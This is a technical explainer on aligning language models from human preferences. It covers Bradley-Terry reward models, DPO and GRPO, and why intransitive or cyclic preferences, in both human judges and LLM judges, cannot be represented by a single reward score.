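# Aligning language models beyond a single reward score: rankings, multiple objectives and Nash policies

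## How are human choices turned into a single reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining teaches the model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF uses many such picks to fit a reward model, a second model that scores each answer with a single number, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher.

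OpenAI established the usual three-stage recipe with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The other main parts are instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical result is right. No such program exists for tone, tact or general usefulness, so the training signal for these still comes from preferences.

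### From a choice to a score

Instruction tuning comes first and produces a model that already answers questions. A language model can be treated as a policy π(y | x), a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The instruction-tuned model is the reference policy π_ref. Later training starts from π_ref and should not move the model too far from it.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date. The other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller picks the polite answer, which adds one entry to the dataset: the prompt x, the winning answer y_w and the losing answer y_l. The entry doesn't record how much better the winner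 was, or why.

To get from such entries to numbers, the standard pipeline assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. Each answer has a score r(x,y), and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

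When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%; each further point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the same prompt changes nothing. Gaps also add up, so if judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2, and under the formula judges must prefer A to C 88% of the time.

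The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned language model with a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the answer and outputs one number. Training follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. In practice the training minimises, on average over the dataset, the loss

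−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

For the two email answers, the loss is 0.69 when their scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 when the polite answer leads by 1 and to 0.13 when it leads by 2, but rises to 1.31 when the blunt answer leads by 1. Each training step therefore shifts the scores to favour the labeller's choice, with less force as that answer's lead grows. Lambert reports that practitioners mostly make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

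A single choice by one labeller is weak evidence for a probability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to estimate each model's score directly. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate N separate scores directly. Regression makes this workable because the reward model computes the score from features of the text, so a choice about one polite email also changes the scores of other polite emails. The score of a new answer is therefore a prediction of how people who have never seen it would judge it.

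### From a score to a changed model

The last stage changes the language model itself. The aim is the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − τ · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The KL term (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and τ sets its price. Much of the literature writes β for τ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

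This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy π* is optimal because the objective for any policy π equals τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*), and the subtracted term reaches its minimum, zero, when π is π*. This policy reweights the reference policy's probability of each answer by the exponential of the answer's score.

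τ determines how strongly training reweights π_ref. Suppose π_ref produces the polite and the blunt email equally often, and the polite one has a reward 1 point higher. With τ = 1, the trained policy favours the polite email by 73 to 27, which matches the judges' split. With τ = 0.5, the ratio is 88 to 12. With τ = 0.1, it is about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never produces the blunt email, though more than a quarter of judges prefer it.

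Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model because there are too many possible answers. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach π*. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds, the policy gives the polite reply to the student who asks about the late assignment.

### Direct preference optimisation

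Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = τ log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).

The troublesome term τ log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the term cancels:

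P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(τ log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − τ log(π*(y' | x)/π_ref(y' | x))).

Now put the policy under training in the place of π*, and apply maximum likelihood to the human choices as before. The DPO loss is

−log σ(τ log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − τ log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

It uses only probabilities that the two language models can compute for a given text. An update raises the probability of the polite email and lowers that of the blunt one. The update is largest when the current log-ratios put the pair in the wrong order.

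DPO still represents preferences with one score per answer. That score is τ log(π/π_ref), and the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with this score as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any Bradley-Terry reward can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt. In principle, DPO can therefore fit all the preferences that a reward model could fit, but no others. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, identify two approximations in standard RLHF: it converts pairwise preferences into pointwise scores, and it relies on a reward model's guesses about unfamiliar answers. They say DPO removes only the second.

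### Offline and on-policy training

Basic DPO is an offline method, meaning it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and generates no answers during training. On-policy training (which many papers call "online") uses answers generated by the current policy, so the feedback is about what the model would write now.

The difference has practical consequences. Zeng and colleagues give a toy case with three answers, in which π_ref splits its probability equally between y₁ and y₂ and the data contain a single comparison, which prefers y₁ to y₂. Any policy that gives y₁ some probability and y₂ none minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives most of its probability to y₃, an answer that no one has judged and π_ref never gives. The RLHF objective rules out such a policy. They also cite an experiment on a public set of dialogue preferences, in which GPT-4 compared the answers of a DPO model with those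 of a model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic on-policy algorithm for RLHF. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. This is a moderate lead on one dataset with one judge. DPO can also use fresh data if one alternates between generating new answers, collecting preferences on them and running DPO again. Fresh data alone can produce a gain, so a fair comparison of objectives has to hold this factor fixed.

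PPO trains a value model alongside the policy, often of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect partway through an answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers and the reward model scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with scores 2, 2, 0 and 0 have advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the tokens (word pieces) of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. A cap limits how far one step can move the policy, and the loss includes a KL penalty. The original experiments, on mathematics, used groups of 64. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the method, also used it in the general post-training of a later model,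 and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with a closer fit to human preferences. GRPO compares the answers in a group by their scores, so it still depends on the Bradley-Terry assumptions if the reward model was trained with them.

### What one score buys

The use of a single reward has lasted for good reasons. Scoring K answers takes K evaluations, while comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2, so a group of 64 answers needs 64 evaluations instead of 2,016. Scores also make any two answers to a prompt comparable, even if no judge saw them side by side. There is always a highest score, so "the best answer" has a meaning. Finally, reinforcement learning was developed over decades to maximise a numerical reward, so it works unchanged.

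Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order to pick the better one, which is less than Bradley-Terry provides. Any increasing transformation of the true score preserves that order. The order is enough for choosing the best of several samples, but the KL-regularised objective also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, as the effect of τ on the two emails showed.

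### How researchers measure the result

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often test a trained policy with an LLM judge, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The most common test of this kind in work on alternatives to a single score is AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer every instruction, and a judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

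Such judges favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that models the judge's preferences using the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. In the same test, this rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is partial. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled rate still varied between 23% and 29% with the length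 its instructions asked for, so differences of a few points between training methods deserve caution.

### Three assumptions

The pipeline rests on three assumptions that the alternatives to it reject, singly or together.

Turning human choices into a single reward assumes that every answer to a prompt has a place on one scale, and that the distances between answers on that scale determine every preference. This excludes a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers each answer to the next and the last to the first.

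The Bradley-Terry formula also treats all labellers as one population. According to Sun and colleagues, it requires that each answer has a fixed true value, that each labeller perceives this value with a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases on two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. Disagreement is then random error around a shared value. If professors consistently chose the polite email and students consistently chose the blunt one, the fitted score would reflect the overall split but not the division between the two groups.

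A single reward also assumes one objective. The polite email is also longer and more detailed than the blunt one, so the labeller's choice does not show which of these qualities decided it. A single score has to combine courtesy, detail, honesty and safety, trading them off at fixed rates. The labellers' choices set those rates implicitly, and the trained policy inherits them.

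## Which preferences can no single score represent?

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, which ranks the answers from worst to best. No reward model can represent preferences that run in a circle, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whatever formula links its scores to people's choices. Other preferences have a clear order, but how strongly people prefer one answer to another doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model can still rank these answers correctly, though Bradley-Terry training may not find that ranking.

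### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three people rank three answers to the same prompt:

- Person 1: A, then B, then C
- Person 2: B, then C, then A
- Person 3: C, then A, then B

Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so every comparison ends 2 to 1. No reward function r can match all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

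Training on these choices still produces scores. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) studies the same problem in Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with players in place of answers. The paper shows that when every pair counts equally, the best-fitting ratings predict each player's total wins exactly. In the three-person example, A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, which adds up to 1. B and C have the same total. Equal scores predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for each answer, so they are the best fit. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although one answer in each pair is actually preferred 67% of the time.

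A reward that is the same for all three answers also gives the policy nothing to learn, so the KL-regularised optimum is π_ref. A rule that must pick one answer does no better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that such a rule has to break the cycle somewhere. Whichever answer it picks, two of the three people prefer another.

Balduzzi and colleagues also re-examined a cycle that earlier researchers had observed among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network version won every game against the program Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings for a set of eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

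### The effect of which pairs people compare

Equal scores best fit the three-person cycle only if labellers compare all three pairs equally often. If nobody compares C with A, the data contain only 2-to-1 preferences for A over B and for B over C. Bradley-Terry fits both exactly and multiplies the odds, so it predicts 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance, that a labeller prefers A to C. But two thirds of the labellers prefer C. The highest-scoring answer depends on which pair is missing, since leaving out A and B instead puts B on top.

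*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities with the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise proves that if no Bradley-Terry reward fits the preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution from which the compared answers are drawn. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's answers may therefore differ from one fitted to the trained policy's answers, even if the judges and their preferences stay the same.

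Cyclic preferences are hard to detect in ordinary preference data. Reward modelling datasets typically include each answer in only one comparison, and such data cannot contain a cycle.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect data that Bradley-Terry is certain to fit. For each prompt, one source writes the winning answers and another independently writes the losing ones. The right score for an answer is then the log of its probability under the first source divided by its probability under the second. Developers can collect such data by using a strong generator for the winning answers and a weak one for the losing answers. But the score then measures how typical an answer is of the strong generator, which may not match what people would prefer.

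### A consistent order with the wrong strengths

Preferences can break the Bradley-Terry model without any cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1 in both cases, and Bradley-Terry multiplies them to get 81 to 1 for A over C:

P(A ≻ C) = 81/82 ≈ 0.99.

If the true value of P(A ≻ C) is 0.7, no scores can produce all three probabilities, even though the right order is A, B, C. A different formula based on score gaps would not help, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Any formula in which a larger gap means a stronger preference therefore puts P(A ≻ C) above 0.9.

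With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C. The order is right, but all three strengths are wrong, and the weakest preference, A over C, appears to be the strongest. These errors are harmless where, as Sun and colleagues argue, only the order matters, but not in KL-regularised training. With τ = 1 and a reference policy that produces A and C equally often, the trained policy produces A seven times as often as C, although the judges prefer A to C only 70% of the time.

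Even when preferences form a consistent order, the fitted scores may not follow it. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time and player 2 beats player 3 almost always. Applied to answers, suppose judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 95%. A majority prefers A to either rival, but A's win rates add up to only 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, while B's add up to 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Since the fit has to reproduce these totals, it gives B the higher score and predicts that judges prefer B to A 61% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. With a small τ, training would push the policy towards B.

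A reward with the correct order exists here, but Bradley-Terry training misses it even with unlimited data, which weakens the defence that order is enough. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proposes a fix for cases where the win probabilities are known. The method transforms them so that large and small margins become nearly equal, computes the ratings, and then reverses the transformation. Because the transformation makes 55% and 95% count almost the same, each answer's total mostly reflects how many rivals it beats, which is two for A, one for B and none for C.

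Bertrand and colleagues also studied results from real games. They gave each player two numbers, one for strength and one for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents. Their chess data covered 4.7 million online games among more than 40,000 players. Among pairs with more than 80 games, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive, meaning it contained no cycles. In 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, the pattern was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Neither dataset contains preferences between texts, so these results don't show whether preferences between language-model answers are transitive.

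In a separate test on artificial games, they measured how far off Elo's predictions were when the games departed from its model. Elo predicted hidden results almost perfectly when the games followed its formula. Its typical error was 10 percentage points when a quarter of the log-odds came from a purely cyclic game, and 28 points in the purely cyclic game itself.

### A test for an exact fit

One calculation detects both cycles and mismatched strengths. Take the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A, and add them up. Under Bradley-Terry each term is a difference between two scores, so the sum is

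(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Balduzzi and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the sum is zero for every triangle of answers, some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces every probability.

For the three-person cycle, the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. For the preferences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, it is 2.20 + 2.20 − 0.85 = 3.55. So preferences with a consistent order can be further from Bradley-Terry than a cycle is. The best Bradley-Terry fits show the same pattern. Compared with predicting the true probabilities, their average excess loss per comparison is about 0.10 for the ordered preferences and 0.06 for the cycle.

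Checking triangles is enough only when the data cover all pairs. When pairs are missing, one has to check longer loops too. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which developed the mathematics behind the test, gives an example with missing pairs in which every triangle passes but a cycle of six items remains.

*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities that could vary freely, while the model has only n − 1 free scores. For 64 answers, 63 scores have to account for 2,016 probabilities. Few real preferences will fit the model exactly, so how far they deviate from it matters more than whether they do.

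Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a measure of how far pairwise preferences are from fitting separate scores. They approximate a table of pairwise preferences by a sum of two parts, one for each answer in the pair, and choose the parts that make the largest error as small as possible. The measure is that remaining error. Applied to log-odds, it is zero for Bradley-Terry preferences. For the three-person cycle it equals log 2, the full size of the log-odds, so separate scores explain none of the pattern.

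### When does any reward exist?

The triangle test concerns exact probabilities. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) set a much weaker requirement in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which the Annals of Statistics has accepted. Under their definition, a reward represents a set of preferences if it scores y above y' whenever a majority prefers y to y', so only the order of the scores matters. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

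The contradiction in the three-person example proves one direction. To prove the other, we can build a list by inserting answers one at a time, placing each just before the first answer on the list that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Each answer on the finished list beats the next one. If there are no cycles, each answer also beats everything further down, because a lower answer that beat a higher one would complete a cycle. Scores that decrease down the list then represent every majority preference.

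Checking for cycles of three answers is also enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle; if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to one of three answers.

This result distinguishes preferences that only Bradley-Terry fails to represent from those that no reward can represent. The 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 preferences have a reward as Liu and colleagues define it, and so do those for which the fit puts B above A, but the three-person cycle does not.

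### Why cycles become almost certain in random rankings

Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is. In their Luce model, each answer has a positive weight and each labeller independently draws a ranking. An answer takes first place with probability proportional to its weight, the next place goes to one of the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. With at least three labellers and weights between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle among n answers is at least

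1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labellers and on the limits. The probability therefore approaches one exponentially fast as answers are added.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with three labellers and equal weights, so that all rankings are equally likely. For one triple of answers, the labellers can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle arises if they hold ABC, BCA and CAB in some order, which can happen in 6 ways, or the three reversed rankings, which can happen in another 6. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 1/18. If the n answers are split into triples that share no answer, the triples are independent, so the probability that none of them cycles is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋, where ⌊n/3⌋ is the number of complete triples. The chance that at least one of them cycles is about 44% for 30 answers, 90% for 120 and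 99.7% for 300. These are lower bounds on the chance of any cycle, because other triples can also cycle.

With unequal weights, each triple still has some minimum chance of cycling, but it can be tiny. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the proof guarantees only a 1 in 216 million chance per triple for three labellers. The true chance may be far higher, because the bound covers even the least favourable weights. Still, "exponentially fast" does not imply that a few dozen answers are enough.

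### Random panels and real populations

In the Luce model, the probability that a random labeller ranks y above y' is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the log of the weight as the score, so a single reward represents the population's preferences exactly. The cycles come from small panels, whose majorities differ by chance from the population's. If the weights all differ and the set of answers stays fixed, adding labellers makes cycles disappear. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the theorem as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but in the theorem the number of answers grows.

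How much the theorem matters for RLHF thus depends on whose preferences the reward should represent. A panel of three people who judge every pair may well have cyclic majorities. If a different person from a large pool judges each pair, the reward model estimates the population's choice probabilities, which have no cycles under the Luce model.

Real populations need not follow that model. If a third of a population holds each of the three rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, asking more people will not remove the cycle. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers and found that about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle. That figure treats all mixes as equally likely, and there is no reason to expect this of actual annotators.

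A cycle may also do little harm. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, three of which form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%. The fourth beats all of them, by 53%, 52% and 51%. No reward can represent every majority here, but the best Bradley-Terry fit still ranks the fourth answer first because it has the largest total of wins, and a policy that always gives this answer has majority support against every alternative. The theorem guarantees only that some cycle exists, not that its margins are large or that it includes the best answers. However, in the same Luce model, an answer that beats all others also becomes rare as the number of answers grows.

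### One inconsistent person or several consistent ones

Liu and colleagues assume that every labeller has a strict ranking, so their cycles arise only from combining different people's preferences. Raheja and Pochhi point out that cycles can also arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, suppose a student is choosing among three replies to a professor and ranks them A, B, C on courtesy, B, C, A on brevity, and C, A, B on honesty. If the student always picks the reply that is better on two of the three qualities, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the same cycle that three voters with these rankings would produce by majority vote.

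When individually consistent people produce a cycle as a group, each of them still has a reward of their own, so separate rewards for individuals or groups can represent preferences that a shared reward cannot. Splitting the data by person doesn't help with the student, whose choices require either a separate score for each quality or a model that compares answers directly.

Pairwise data is often not enough to distinguish the two sources, since either can produce a 2-to-1 cycle. The preferences of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C are more informative. If every judge had a fixed ranking, at most 10% could put B above A and at most 10% could put C above B, so at least 80% must put A above C. If the true value is 0.7, at least some judges don't choose from a fixed ranking.

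Judges may not read every pair with the same care. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a judge whose attention scales the reward difference between two answers, and shows that when attention is uneven, the log-odds around a loop generally don't sum to zero. A judge with consistent values who gave the comparison of A with C about a fifth of the attention given to the other two would produce exactly 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. By contrast, a steady preference for short answers or familiar formats can pass the test for an exact fit, and Bradley-Terry scores then represent it as part of the answer's quality.

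## How often do real preferences form cycles?

A judge who has no preferences and chooses by coin flip will produce cycles in 25% of triples, on average. Suppose the judge flips a coin to choose between answers A and B, between B and C, and between C and A. The three flips have eight equally likely outcomes, and in two of them each answer wins once and loses once, which makes a cycle.

Judges with a consistent order also produce some cycles if they make occasional mistakes. Suppose a judge ranks answers A, B, C and picks the wrong one in a fraction e of comparisons, independently each time. A cycle appears if the judge gets only A against C wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or gets both other pairs wrong and A against C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). These add up to e(1 − e), so an error rate of 5% gives cycles in about 5% of triples and an error rate of 20% gives them in 16%.

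People disagree about model answers often enough that their combined choices could form cycles even if they all shared one ranking. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites 65.7% agreement between human annotators on open-ended tasks. If all the disagreement came from random errors in applying a shared ranking, each annotator would err on about 22% of comparisons. If three different annotators then each compared one pair from a set of three answers, their choices would form a cycle 17% of the time.

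### One person choosing repeatedly

In the classic experiment on individuals, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gamble paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each further gamble paid 25 cents less and had a probability 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Students saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities as sectors of a wheel, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to notice. Tversky expected their choices to form a cycle because they would take the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the set and the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

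Tversky screened 18 students, kept eight who had shown signs of the pattern, and had each of them judge every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight chose as he expected. The repetition makes this stronger evidence than a single cycle, since random slips tend to cancel out over 20 rounds. But he selected both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, so his results are weak evidence of how common cycles are.

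Later researchers doubted even the cycles he found. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found only one student whose choices clearly departed from a consistent order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, suggested that a person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but a different one from round to round. When they repeated the gamble experiment with new participants, changing rankings could account for nearly all of the choices.

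### Human votes on language models

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined seven tables of win rates between models, most of them from Chatbot Arena. The tables cover text, search, vision, image generation and video generation. Each has a Condorcet winner, a model that wins more than half of its comparisons against each rival. In the Arena's text conversations, GPT-4 beat every other model they selected.

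Four of the seven tables, including the one that GPT-4 tops, violate a stronger condition called weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. In the GPT-4 table, RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B, which beat GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, but RWKV did not beat GPT4All. All seven tables violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires X to beat Z by at least the larger of the other two margins. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this strong condition.

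Many of these violations may be due to chance. In one image-generation table, model B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52%, and C beats B 51%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons of a single pair. For the Arena text conversations, Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison per pair, so a single vote could decide which model beat the other. The Condorcet winner in the image-generation table is less likely to be due to chance, because it won at least 60% of its comparisons with every rival.

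Cycles among models are also different from cycles among answers. A reward model scores the answers to one prompt at a time, so only a cycle among answers to the same prompt contradicts it. Suppose all judges rank the answers from models X, Y and Z in that order on a coding question, in the order Y, Z, X on a poem, and in the order Z, X, Y on a letter. X then beats Y on two prompts out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. The models form a cycle, yet one reward can represent every judgement. Cycles among answers can also be hidden when results are combined across prompts. If half of the prompts have a cycle in one direction and half have it in the other, every model beats each of the others half the time, and the table of win rates shows no cycle.

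We can't tell from any of these votes how often one person's choices among several answers to the same prompt form a cycle. Arena votes and the human annotations that Yu and colleagues used cover only two answers per question. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but most of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange. For these, the underlying dataset counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later than its rival and still has the higher vote score. Labels derived from a score cannot contain a cycle, whatever the voters would have chosen in direct comparisons.

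### Language models as judges

LLM judges are cheap enough to compare every pair, so the evidence about them is better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the resulting preferences.

They first measured the violation rate, the percentage of instructions on which a judge's preferences among three answers break transitivity. This rate treats a slight preference the same as a strong one, so they also measured the degree of non-transitivity, using soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD). For each pair of answers, they calculated the probability that Bradley-Terry implies from the other two pairs and measured its distance from the judge's actual probability. SNTD is the average distance over the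 three pairs, and it is zero when the log-odds around the three answers add up to zero.

For each combination of large and small quality gaps, they chose one representative triple of models:

| Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | GPT-4-Turbo violations | GPT-4-Turbo SNTD | GPT-3.5-Turbo violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo SNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 3.98% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 0.265 |
| Large | Small | 5.96% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.259 |
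| Small | Large | 3.98% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 0.263 |
| Small | Small | 8.45% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 0.263 |

GPT-4-Turbo's violation rate doubled when all three models were close in quality. Across all triples of the 20 models in the study, both measures were also highest when the gaps in quality were smallest. This matters for training because the answers a policy samples for one prompt are often close in quality too.

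GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate stayed close to the 25% that coin flips would give. On more than 96% of instructions, it changed at least one of its three preferences when the answers swapped places. Averaging two opposite verdicts leaves a near tie, which a small disturbance can turn into a preference for either answer. GPT-4-Turbo had much less of this position bias, and some of its violations occurred on instructions where all three preferences stayed the same after the swap. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that position bias is only part of the cause, and that the judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs. Still, by the formula above, independent errors in 4% to 9% of comparisons would be enough to produce GPT-4-Turbo's rates.

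Changing the judge's prompt did not solve the problem. Giving the judge a checklist reduced violations slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased violations, and allowing it to declare a tie increased both.

After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models, but the averages still did not fit Bradley-Terry exactly. GPT-4-Turbo drew level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small departures like this can reorder models of similar quality when a leaderboard compares them all with a single opponent, as AlpacaEval does. When the researchers changed the opponent, only 61% of models kept their rank on average. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results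 raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, with length control in both cases. Bradley-Terry can therefore summarise a tournament well even when some of the individual judgements violate it.

Cycle rates vary widely among newer judges. Jahan and colleagues tested three on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They asked each judge three times and took the majority verdict, which should remove some random variation. These rates may not be directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. In Jahan and colleagues' example of an untestable triple, one answer wins the first two comparisons, so the third cannot close a cycle. If they excluded all such triples and tested only chains, in which A beats B and B beats C, the baseline from random verdicts would be a 50% cycle rate.

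Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, because they count something else. For each question, they took answers from seven models and looked for groups in which a chain of preferences leads from any answer to any other. The 68% is the share of answers in such groups. One loop can place many answers in a group, and deciding each comparison by coin flip would place 96% of answers in one. They also treat a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and let a chain pass through a tie in either direction. If the judge prefers A to B but rates both as tied with C, all three answers count, though they don't form a strict cycle.

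### Noise to remove, or several orderings?

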